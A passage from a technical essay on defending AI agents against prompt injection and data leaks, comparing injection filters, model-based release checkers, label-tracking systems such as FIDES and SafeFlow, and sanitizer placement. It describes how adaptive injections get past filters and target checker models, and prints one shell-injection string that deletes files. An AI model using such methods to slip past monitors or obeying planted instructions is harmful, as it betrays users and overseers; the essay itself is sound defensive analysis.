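| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

Attack success also depends on the agent's own model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, adapted attacks got past PIGuard and succeeded in only 4.6% of cases. With PIGuard or ProtectAI in place, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by a quarter to a half on every model.

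The filters were weakest when the user let outside content determine the action, as in "do everything on my to-do list". On such tasks, 46% to 54% of the adapted attacks succeeded against each of the three filters. When the user had stated the action and all its details, the success rate against PIGuard was 17.3%. A to-do list consists of instructions, so a filter that detects instructions can't tell a planted item from a genuine one.

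*AgentDyn* (2026) describes a benchmark in which every task includes helpful instructions from third parties. It tested nine defenses, some of them nearly perfect on AgentDojo. Several did not stop the attacks, and most of the others blocked too much legitimate content. A complaints desk has the same difficulty, because "Please call me back after six" is an instruction from an outsider that the company wants its agent to follow.

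According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), fixed attacks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025, but adaptive attacks still succeed. In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), Datta, Umble and colleagues present a filter that scores how well each sentence of an outside text fits the user's request and the other sentences. It removes the sentences that don't fit, along with closely related ones. They report attack success of nearly zero, but the Sanitizer's rate was also zero until somebody adapted the attacks to it.

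### Why a miss rate of 0.47% is not a bound

Let miss(*x*) be the probability that a filter leaves the injection *x* in place. A benchmark measures an average,

*m* = Σ *p*(*x*) · miss(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the share of the test attacks that are of type *x*. An attacker doesn't pick attacks at random in these proportions. What matters for security is the largest value of miss(*x*) among all the texts an attacker could write, and that can be 1 even if *m* is 0.0047. Suppose a filter always stops 995 of 1,000 test attacks and always misses the other five. Its miss rate is 0.5%, but an attacker who finds one of the five gets past it every time.

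Measured recall predicts a redactor's performance better than an injection filter's, because customers don't choose their names to escape detection. If the test texts resemble the complaints the company receives, the measured recall gives a fair estimate of the share of names the redactor will miss. No test set can represent future injections as well, because attackers can change them in response to the filter.

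Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure gets through eventually. If each attempt independently has a 0.47% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is 1 − 0.9953ⁿ:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 21.0% |
| 150 | 50.7% |
| 500 | 90.5% |

An attack succeeds only if the agent also acts on the injection, so the chance of a successful attack is lower than these figures. But an attacker can try many times, since anyone can send the pump company 500 complaints.

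A filter also can't catch an attack that contains no instruction, like the invoice with the attacker's bank account. If a complaint gives a false address for the supplier, clearing the "untrusted" label would let the agent rely on an address that the filter never checked.

### A model that approves releases

FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, uses a model as a release checker for outgoing private data. Each private record carries a label naming its owner, which the system takes from existing information such as an email's sender field. Ordinary code intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It allows messages to approved recipients and blocks messages to blacklisted ones. For other recipients, it calls the release checker when the labels alone don't permit the message.

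The checker is a separate model call that receives the full text of the protected records the agent may have drawn on and the exact text the agent proposes to send. It returns only the word SAFE or BLOCKED, because an explanation could reveal what the records contain.

The paper gives several reasons why this checker should be hard to manipulate. The checker never receives the conversation in which an attacker tries to persuade the agent. It only has to choose between two answers about two texts. And because code determines when to call it and which records to include, an attacker can't avoid the check by convincing the agent that a request has nothing to do with privacy.

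To test this, the researchers disguised requests for private data as ordinary shared work. An earlier defense that relied on instructions to the agent's own model leaked 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items, depending on the disguise. FlowSeal leaked 0.5% to 2.3%, and no more than 3.3% in any of the main tests. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defenses.

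The researchers also changed one part of FlowSeal at a time:

| Version | Private items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Checker always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Checker always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |
| Interception switched off | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Agent gets no guidance about the system | 8.8% | 74.4% |

Leakage is about 50 times higher when the checker approves everything, so its judgment matters. The version that blocks everything works like the removal test, in which the sanitizer no longer clears any label. That version completed no harmless tasks, because every recipient in the test was unknown and the record owners ignored requests for permission. All of FlowSeal's usefulness in this test therefore came from the model's decisions to clear labels.

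The checker fails most often on paraphrase. It sometimes passes private facts stated in different words, and sometimes blocks a message that mentions a record without revealing its contents. FlowSeal also shared too little. In a test where the owner would consent if asked, it delivered 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defenses. This was partly because FlowSeal's agent asked for consent less often. In a trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, FlowSeal's leak rate was 0%, compared with 34.7% for another defense. But the trial counted only word-for-word copies, so it would have missed paraphrased leaks.

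An attacker may also be able to influence one of the checker's two inputs, the proposed text, because the agent writes it after reading the attacker's messages. At the pump company, a hostile customer would write the other input too, because the protected record is the customer's complaint. The complaint could contain text aimed at the checker. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* excludes prompt injection from the attacks it considers, so its leakage figures don't cover this case.

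### SafeFlow's conditions for release

Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SafeFlow*, don't let a model's opinion release anything. Their system protects teams of agents, where an attacker can divide a harmful task into steps that look harmless. One agent reads a file of credentials, another rewrites its contents, and a third sends an email. SafeFlow passes labels along with every message and delegated task. It holds back irreversible actions until it has examined the whole workflow, and then releases an action only if three conditions are met:

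- The user's legitimate task requires the action.
- The task authorizes its target, such as the recipient of an email.
- No rule forbids the combination of source and action, such as credentials leading to an outside email.

A model may point out evidence for these checks, but its explanations "cannot clear a taint". Models still influence the result because they assign the first labels, plan the subtasks and summarize each step. If a model fails to detect credentials in a file, the release passes because no rule about credentials applies.

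On four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced average attack success from 69.3% to 12.7%, while the agents still completed about 90% of harmless tasks. It added 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to the average harmful workflow. Varying the labels shows where the protection comes from:

| Version | Successful attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven kinds of label (standard) | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| Seven kinds, but only three pass between agents | 22.8% | 6.3% |
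| Four kinds | 22.1% | 5.4% |
| Fourteen kinds | 8.9% | 7.4% |

Dai and colleagues removed stages one at a time and found that label propagation made the biggest difference on every benchmark. It mattered more than the model's summaries or the final check, because the final check can't match a source to an action if the label was lost along the way. When the model summarized each step without information from earlier ones, 25.4% of attacks succeeded, about twice as many as with the full history.

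Attacks designed to hide the evidence from SafeFlow succeeded in 20.9% to 24.5% of cases. Requiring several conditions limits the effect of a single wrong answer, but an attacker can still target the models that supply the evidence.

### FIDES: hiding untrusted text from the planner

A structural defense doesn't need to recognize hostile text. FIDES, the system of Costa and colleagues, controls where such text can go. Its *planner*, the component that chooses each tool call with the help of a language model, works as follows:

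1. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, the planner stores the data in a variable. Its model receives only the variable's name.
2. The model can pass the variable to another tool by name. The tool receives the content and its label, and the label of the conversation stays the same.
3. If the planner needs an answer from the hidden text, it sends a question to an isolated model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, which inherits the labels of everything used to produce it.
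4. The planner can open a variable and read it, but this adds the variable's label to the conversation and may rule out later actions.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with the policy.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The isolated model writes the summary, and the planner passes it on without reading it. An injection in one of the emails can corrupt the summary, but it can't make the planner choose another recipient.

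Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the hidden text. For these, FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to a small type, such as yes or no, or one entry from a fixed list. The software that generates the answer then rules out any other output. FIDES adds the type to the label and orders types by how much information they can carry:

yes/no ⊑ entry from a fixed list ⊑ free text.

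A policy can then let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence an important action but forbid untrusted free text from doing so. This is a form of endorsement, and it limits the attacker's influence no matter how cleverly they write.

### One bit can still be the wrong answer

Suppose the pump company alerts its safety officer when a complaint reports an injury:

```
complaint = read_complaint()
injury = ask_isolated_model("Does the customer report an injury?",
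                            complaint, output=yes_or_no)
if injury:
    alert_safety_officer()
```

The complaint can affect the rest of the program only through `injury`, which has two possible values. As with a fixed list of categories, the number of values limits the sender's influence, here to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. No complaint can add a recipient or a third action.

The attacker may still decide which of the two outcomes occurs. A false report can trigger the alert, and text aimed at the isolated model might make it answer "no" about a real injury. If the question were "Should we refund this customer?", that one bit would decide a payment. Limiting the information in an answer does not limit the harm a wrong answer can do, so the company should use such an answer only where it could accept either outcome for any complaint. It also has to count the questions, because ten yes-or-no answers allow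 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

Other channels need their own limits. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an agent checks whether any recent email asks for a meeting and, if so, adds the meeting to the calendar. The isolated model first answers yes or no, then extracts the date and participants into a hidden variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool. The sender has one bit of influence over whether a meeting appears, but can freely choose its date and participants.

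### What FIDES prevents and what it costs

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an ordinary planner without policy checks carried out 152 injections. FIDES carried out 21 without the checks and none with them. The ordinary planner also carried out none once the researchers added the checks, so the checks account for the zero. Hiding text in variables mainly preserves usefulness, as the share of tasks completed without an attack shows:

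| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary planner with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

A better model recovers part of the loss. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, because o1 was better at working with variables. Other losses are intended. For example, several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

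The zero depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labeled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, but a company can't know which fields future attacks will target. The version they tested also lacked the restricted answer types, so the results are not evidence for the one-bit argument, which is based on counting possible outputs.

Ma and colleagues included two other defenses that track information flow, CaMeL and ROPE, in their adaptive tests. They argue that rewording an injection can't defeat either one if the defense's policies are correct. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it lost the most usefulness on four of the five models. ROPE lost at most seven percentage points of usefulness, and at most 11% of attacks succeeded against it in any group of tasks.

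### Clearing a label or only objecting

These designs differ in how they combine a model's answer with fixed rules. Let *R* mean that the rules permit an action and *M* that the model approves it. A system that lets the model clear a label allows the action if

*R* or *M*,

and a system that lets the model only object allows it if

*R* and *M*.

FlowSeal allows a message to go out if either the labels permit it or the checker returns SAFE, so every mistaken SAFE is an exception to its security theorem. A system that requires approval from both the rules and the model allows only actions that the rules would have allowed anyway. Anything proved about the rules then stays true even if an attacker controls all of the model's output.

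*Agent libOS* takes the second position. Its classifier is off by default, and the output format has no field for "allow". The classifier's findings can stop the system from granting an automatic permission or send a request to a person for review, but they can't change a label or replace a missing permission. The system grants automatic permissions only for a fixed list of low-risk operations, such as reading a file, and only when every other condition already holds.

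A model that can only flag messages may still delay harmless ones by mistake, and an attacker can provoke false alarms on purpose. Costa and colleagues note that people tire of frequent confirmation requests, so sending more cases to a person doesn't guarantee careful review.

The best argument for letting a model clear labels is that an agent may be able to do very little otherwise. FlowSeal completed no harmless tasks when its checker blocked everything, and it leaked far less than defenses that relied on the agent's own judgment. A company may reasonably let a model clear labels if a rare leak is tolerable and an attacker has few chances to try again. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might mark a document as trusted after an injection classifier has examined it, but warn that relying on such classifiers can weaken the guarantee.

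The evidence favors fixed rules over language models wherever someone can write such rules. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. An output check written in ordinary code let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks. However, the check was protecting particular secrets planted in advance, which are easier to protect than the meaning of a complaint.

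A filter can be useful even if the taint checker never treats its output as clean. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a defense that separates cleaning a text from deciding whether an action's target is acceptable. Blocking a harmful action doesn't help the user if the agent has already read the injection and keeps working for the attacker, so SPILLWAY's sanitizer first removes suspicious text, using rules instead of a model. If the removed text named a target that the system has refused, that target can't go to a later judge for approval. The sanitizer's findings can therefore make the decision stricter, and if it misses an injection, the system still checks the action's target separately.

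The pump company can follow the same pattern. It can filter each complaint to keep the agent on task, and give the filter the transfer rule of an ordinary step:

output label = input label.

The complaint then stays "untrusted", and the supplier's address must come from the company's own program. For outgoing emails, a model can flag summaries that seem to identify the customer. If the model flags a summary, the email goes to an employee. The "identifying" label stays in place if the model flags nothing.

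## Sanitizers with wrong labels or in the wrong place

A redactor can do exactly what its author meant while the checker's rule for it is wrong. The programming language Perl has a built-in rule that allows this error. Its optional *taint mode* marks command-line arguments, environment variables and all file input as tainted. It stops a program that uses tainted data in a command that starts a shell or changes files. To clear the taint, a programmer matches the data against a pattern and keeps the part that the pattern captures, which Perl calls `$1`:

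```
$safe = $1 if $address =~ /^([-\@\w.]+)$/;   # letters, digits, _ - @ .
$safe = $1 if $address =~ /(.+)/;            # anything
```

The first pattern accepts only characters that normally have no special meaning to a shell. The second accepts any text, including a shell command, but Perl clears the taint in both cases. Perl's security manual warns about this. Perl doesn't check what the pattern lets through and relies on the programmer who uses the captured text to have thought about the pattern. The removal test can't distinguish the two lines either, since both verdicts depend on the same rule.

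Taint can also disappear by accident. Perl never taints the keys of a hash, which is Perl's lookup table. A script might count how many complaints mention each email address, using the addresses as keys, and then pass every key to a mail command. Perl would treat those addresses as clean even though the script never checked them against a pattern.

Perl withholds clearance in one case, when a program uses locale settings. These settings determine what counts as a letter and come from outside the program, so the first pattern no longer clears the taint. This guards against an outsider changing the meaning of a good pattern. Perl does not guard against a programmer writing a bad pattern, and its manual describes taint checks as "intended to prevent stupid mistakes, not to remove the need for thought."

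### A log redactor in front of a shell command

A sanitizer may also get credit for the wrong kind of protection. Suppose the pump company's agent searches the parts catalog for the words in a complaint:

```
fault = redactSecret(complaint)
run_shell("grep '" + fault + "' parts.txt")
```

The company wrote `redactSecret` to keep passwords out of its logs. The complaint `valve'; rm -r orders; '` contains no password, so `redactSecret` correctly returns it unchanged. The shell then runs the `rm` command and deletes the order files. A checker that clears all taint after `redactSecret` would pass this program.

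*agent-shield 0.8.7*, a scanner for AI agent extensions with source code on Docs.rs, avoids this mistake by keeping four separate lists of function names. It checks four kinds of sink: shell commands, file paths, network addresses and dynamically executed code.

| List | Example | Sink it makes safe |
|---|---|---|
| Path checks | `validatePath` | file paths |
| Network checks | `validateUrl` | network addresses |
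| Type conversions | `parseInt` | none |
| Redactors | `redactSecret` | none |

The scanner treats redactors as sanitizers only in its analysis of leaked credentials. One of its tests passes three redacted values to a function that uses them as file paths, and confirms that the scanner still treats all three as tainted. The scanner does not treat type conversions as sanitizers because its list of them includes `str`, which returns text unchanged.

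### Recognizing sanitizers by name

Separate lists prevent confusion between kinds, but the scanner still has to decide which functions belong on each list, and it does this by name. It compares the full name with the lists, and then the part after the last dot. If neither matches, it ignores capitals, hyphens and underscores and looks for certain beginnings and keywords. A name that starts with "validate" and contains "path" counts as a path check, and one that starts with "validate" and contains "url", "uri", "host" or "domain" counts as a network check. These rules misclassify some ordinary functions:

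| Function | What it does | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| `Promise.resolve` | wraps a value for later use in JavaScript | path check |
| `validate_security_code` | checks the code on a payment card | network check, because "security" contains "uri" |
| `redact` | redacts the pump company's summaries | not a sanitizer |

The third error can only cause a false alarm, but the first two can hide a real flow. Even when the scanner identifies a function correctly, the function may do less than its label implies. For example, the path list includes `path.normalize`, which simplifies a path without confining it to any directory. The network list, by contrast, leaves out functions that only parse an address, because parsing doesn't check whether the address is allowed.

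Krishnegowda (2026) defends relying on names in *How I Built a Static Analyzer for Prompt Injection*. He points out that a language model also chooses tools by their names and descriptions, so well-written agent code needs descriptive ones. His tool, agentic-guard, looks for known phrases in both. He acknowledges that it misses a tool called `process` that sends email, and he plans to add a rule that inspects the code inside tools.

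A tool's name is better evidence that it is a source or sink than that it is a sanitizer. The name `read_email` is a good clue to what a model will use the tool for, while `redact` indicates only what the programmer wanted the code to do. The pump company should therefore list its redactor by its exact location in the code, include the evidence that it works, and review the entry whenever the code changes.

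### A correct sanitizer on the wrong input

A sanitizer with the right label can still process the wrong data. In the report task of Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, where an agent sends Alice the approved fields of a private report, the mail tool accepts any Public text. The policy therefore also needs an *origin rule*, which requires the email's body to come from `Sanitize`. An attacker can satisfy both requirements with a decoy:

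1. The agent reads the attacker's text from an outside source.
2. It runs `Sanitize` on that text.
3. It sends the result to Alice.

Nothing private leaks, but Alice receives the attacker's text instead of the report. The decoy also uses up the task's only permission to run `Sanitize`, so the agent can't release the real report afterward.

A second origin rule fixes this by requiring the input of `Sanitize` to come from `Read`, the tool that fetches the report. With this rule, the monitor rejects the decoy and still permits all six orders in which the agent can legitimately complete the task. To apply the rules, the monitor stores every result with the identity of the call that produced it. It compares these identities instead of the texts, so identical text from another tool doesn't qualify. A policy can name operations, such as copying, that preserve a value's origin. A value merged from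 two different results doesn't inherit the origin of either.

The tests with live agents used an earlier policy that had no origin rules. None of the attacks exploited this gap, but when the researchers replayed the recorded calls, the earlier policy allowed five that a hand-written guard rejected. The rule about the email's body now rejects all five.

The checks take little time, and in local tests whole workflows of three to five calls took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, including the tools. Writing the policy is the larger burden, because the monitor can't infer a requirement that the policy leaves out, so somebody has to think of every rule. Like the rest of Agenra, the rules also assume that the tools' declarations are accurate and that `Sanitize` works correctly.

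### Redacting too early, merging back and sending the original

The position of a redactor matters as much as its input. Mail programs often send text in an encoding called base64, in which "Maria Keller" becomes `TWFyaWEgS2VsbGVy`. Suppose the company redacts the message before decoding it:

```
clean = redact(message)
body  = decode(clean)
send_email(to=SUPPLIER, body=body)
```

The redactor finds no name in the encoded text, and the next line decodes the text, which makes the name readable again. A taint checker passes the pipeline because `decode` is an ordinary step and its input no longer has the "secret" label. A marker run detects the error only if the invented customer's complaint is encoded the same way. A checker could also add the "secret" label to every decoder's output, which would force the company to redact after decoding.

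Language models can act as decoders too. If a customer writes her account number as "four four seven one, zero zero nine three", a redactor that looks for digits misses it, and a model may then write 4471-0093 in its summary. The running example avoids this by redacting the summary, but a company that also wants to keep private data from the model's provider has to redact the model's input as well.

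Even when the redactor works, appending the raw complaint to the redacted summary or sending `summary` instead of `clean` puts unredacted text into the email, as described earlier. Replacing placeholders such as `PERSON_1` with the real names before sending has the same effect as appending the complaint. The checker detects this only if the table that links placeholders to names carries the "secret" label.

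| Mistake | Check that `redact` runs before `send_email` | Taint labels |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding after redaction | passes | pass |
| Appending the complaint | passes | fail |
| Sending the original | passes | fail |

*A security check with no model in it*, by bamdad, describes taintline, a tool that examines the log of an agent's run and reports a flow if text from an untrusted source reappears in a later sink. It clears the flow if a sanitizing step, such as redaction, came in between. As described, the rule requires only that the step come between source and sink, even if the sink doesn't receive the step's output. If an agent redacts some text but then emails the original, taintline would find the original text in the email and then dismiss the finding. bamdad presents the tool as a simple, repeatable check for blatant cases, and notes that it misses text that has changed too much to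 match literally.

### Placing sanitizers automatically

Livshits and Chong, in *Towards Fully Automatic Placement of Security Sanitizers and Declassifiers*, argue that programmers shouldn't choose these positions at all. A programmer writes a table that gives the right sanitizer for each pair of source and sink, and a tool inserts the calls. The pump company's table might be:

| Source | Email to supplier | Email to billing |
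|---|---|---|
| Complaint | `redact` | none |
| Public manual | none | none |

A placement is valid if every value going from a source to a sink passes through the sanitizer in the table exactly once and through no other sanitizer. Applying a sanitizer twice can change the result, as it did for five of 24 sanitizers in an earlier study.

Sometimes no fixed position for a redaction step is right for all the data. Suppose complaints and manual pages both pass through a formatting step before the program chooses a recipient, such as billing or the supplier. Redacting at the formatting step would remove account numbers that billing needs. Redacting everything sent to the supplier would also process the manual pages, where the redactor might mistake part numbers for account numbers.

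Livshits and Chong first tried fixed positions, placing a sanitizer only where all data passing through needed it. In seven business web applications, this covered between 50% and 93% of the paths from a source to a sink. Their second method tags a value with its source's type at run time, just before data from different sources mixes. The tag travels with the value, and the program applies the right sanitizer once the choice no longer depends on the destination. In the example, the program would tag complaints before formatting and redact only tagged texts on the way to the supplier. Livshits and Chong prove that this method always gives a valid placement.

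How much code the tool must add depends on how tangled the data flow is. In one small application, it had to add code at 6 of 142 connections between program parts, and in the largest, at 11,686 of 17,732. Livshits and Chong didn't measure the resulting slowdown. The method relies on the table, the sanitizers' code and a complete map of the program's data flow. It also gives each value a single source type, which doesn't fit a model's summary that combines a complaint and a manual page.

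### Human approval as a sanitizer

Some checkers treat a person's approval as a sanitizer. Krishnegowda assumes that a language model may carry text from any of an agent's tools to any other, so his tool raises an alarm for every agent that can both read and send email. The alarm goes away if the program pauses for approval before sending, and he compares this pause to a sanitizer that breaks the connection. The taintline description also lists approval among the steps that clear a flow.

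Clicking "approve" doesn't change the data. If the summary contains Maria Keller's name, the approved email contains it too. In PACE, user authorization lets a call go ahead but doesn't cut its path. In Agenra, by Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, approval doesn't change any label, and approving the raw report can't override the rule that only Public data may go out.

Approval can still be a legitimate decision about the data. If an employee with authority over customer records reads the exact email and decides that the supplier may have it, she declassifies that email. If she checks the recipient's address against the supplier's contract and confirms it, she endorses the address. Neither decision includes the other, so a single click on "approve" should count as both only if she has checked both the email and the address.

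A checker can give an approval three different effects. Suppose the employee approves an unredacted summary for the supplier, and the agent later tries to send the same summary to a mailing list:

| Effect of approval | Email to supplier | Later email to mailing list |
|---|---|---|
| Clears the summary's "secret" label | passes | passes |
| Permits one exact email despite the label | passes | blocked |
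| Adds a requirement but leaves the label rules in force | blocked | blocked |

Clearing the label turns a decision about one email into permission for every later use of the text. The single-use approvals in *Agent libOS* have the second effect, and Agenra's have the third. An Agenra approval covers one operation with exact arguments. The monitor marks it as used before the tool runs, so a failed tool call still uses up the approval. The agent needs a new approval if it edits the summary or generates an identical one.

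This precision takes more of the reviewer's time. The monitor also depends on the reviewer's judgment, since it can check only that an approval exists. A tool that looks for a pause in the code can check even less. It can't determine whether the reviewer will see the whole email or only the question "Send email to supplier?"

### Labels that record how data was cleaned

When a checker deletes the "secret" mark, it also deletes the record that the data was ever sensitive. Suppose a company discovers that version 2.3 of its redactor missed surnames with accents. If its agent's memory contains thousands of summaries from version 2.3 and later versions, all labeled only "untrusted", the checker can't identify the ones from version 2.3 and block them.

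Instead of deleting the mark, the checker can add a note to it:

| Value | Label |
|---|---|
| `summary` | secret (raw), untrusted |
| `clean` | secret (redacted by 2.3), untrusted |
| `clean` with `complaint` appended | secret (redacted by 2.3), secret (raw), untrusted |

The policy for `send_email` then lists the versions it accepts and requires every "secret" entry to have an accepted note. Labels can still be combined by union as usual, because appending the raw complaint adds an entry that the policy rejects. When the company removes version 2.3 from the list, every stored summary from that version fails at its next use, and the company can redact the original again.

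The scanner on Docs.rs uses a simple form of such labels. It stores `path:validatePath` instead of a bare "sanitized" mark and compares the entry with each sink. If every known call to a function passes values that are safe for one sink, the scanner marks the function's input as safe for that sink only. It does this even for functions that outside programs can call, as long as it has found at least one caller. An unknown caller could pass unchecked data, so the label may hold only for the known callers.

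Detailed labels take more storage, and someone has to maintain the list of accepted versions. The checker also depends on the labels being accurate. If the redactor uses a language model, a version number such as "2.3" should identify the model, its instructions and the surrounding code, because a change to any of them can change what the redactor misses.

### Letting sanitized data through and logging it

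Amir-Mohammadian and Skalka, in *In-Depth Enforcement of Dynamic Integrity Taint Analysis*, add a third level between tainted and untainted. Their method rewrites a Java program so that it tracks these levels as it runs. A sanitizer can raise tainted data only to "maybe tainted", and a value computed from several inputs gets the lowest level among them. At each sink, the program acts on the level:

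| Data at the sink | Logged | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tainted | yes | no |
| Maybe tainted | yes | yes |
| Untainted | no | yes |

They developed the method after finding a flaw in OpenMRS, a medical records system. OpenMRS validates patient names against a strict pattern, but it checks visit type names only for length and blank fields. An attacker could therefore store a script as a visit type name, and it would run in the browser of anyone who opened the list. A checker that counted this validator as a full sanitizer would let the script through without logging it. With the third level, the script would still get through, but it would appear in the log.

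Amir-Mohammadian and Skalka prove, for a simplified version of Java, that the rewritten program blocks and logs what the policy requires. The proof covers only explicit flows and assumes the programmers are not malicious. They later implemented the method for OpenMRS, measured the overhead and judged it practical (*Maybe-tainted data*, 2020).

Logging works better for errors that can be reversed. The company can correct a wrong order after finding it in the log, but it can't make the supplier forget Maria Keller's name. The log would still show which customers to notify once somebody discovers the redactor's fault. It would be large, because every redacted email counts as "maybe tainted", and it would need the "secret" label itself, because it would contain every name that the redactor missed.

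### Contracts between pipeline stages

Logs help after an error, whereas contracts between stages can stop some errors before an action takes effect. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, describe a system in which each stage has a contract that specifies four things: what it requires from earlier stages, what it guarantees to later ones, which fields it must leave unchanged, and how it may change the rest. A verifier checks the contracts during the run, and an action goes ahead only if every stage has met its own. The pump company's contracts might be:

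| Stage | Requires | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| `decode` | a complaint from the complaints desk | plain text |
| `redact` | plain text | redacted text |
| `send_email` | redacted text, unchanged since redaction | one email to the approved address |

If a programmer put `redact` before `decode`, the verifier would find no guarantee of plain text and stop the run. It would also stop the run if a later stage appended the complaint, because the text would have changed since redaction.

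Signatures alone wouldn't be enough. In an example from Zheng and Yang, a policy check approves a payment to "merchant 9", and the next stage replaces this alias with a bank account number. An attacker who controls that stage can insert their own account number and sign the result. The signature proves who made the change, but not that the account belongs to the merchant. CONTINUITY therefore requires a signed statement from a trusted directory that links the alias to the account.

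The system also restricts the use of untrusted data. A value from an invoice may fill a protected field only with a signed *release*, which specifies the source, the exact value, the field, the task and an expiry time. The release also sets a condition, such as that the amount must be between 1 and 20,000 cents. A release for one amount doesn't permit another, even if both meet the condition. Just before the action, the system checks a single-use permit for that exact action.

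Zheng and Yang, who founded ZAST.AI, tested a prototype on 2,560 simulated attacks built from 32 types of fault. None of the attacks caused a harmful action, and all 700 legitimate tasks finished. With a policy check and a permit for the final action, but no checks on the steps between them, 65.6% of the attacks succeeded. The test involved no language model, and they designed the faults themselves, so the results show only that the prototype enforces its rules on these cases, not how often real attacks would succeed.

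Verifying a run took a median of 4.2 milliseconds, and the whole process from the first stage to the action took 7.2 milliseconds, excluding network and model time. The proof was about 12 kilobytes for a run with three stages and about 49 kilobytes for a run with 20. Someone also has to write the contracts, manage the signing keys and route every possible outside action through the verifier.

The verifier trusts the keys, the directory and whoever signs the releases. It can confirm that `redact` ran on plain text and that nobody changed the result, but it cannot confirm that the result contains no names. Zheng and Yang acknowledge that if a trusted component reaches a wrong conclusion, the system will preserve and enforce that conclusion.
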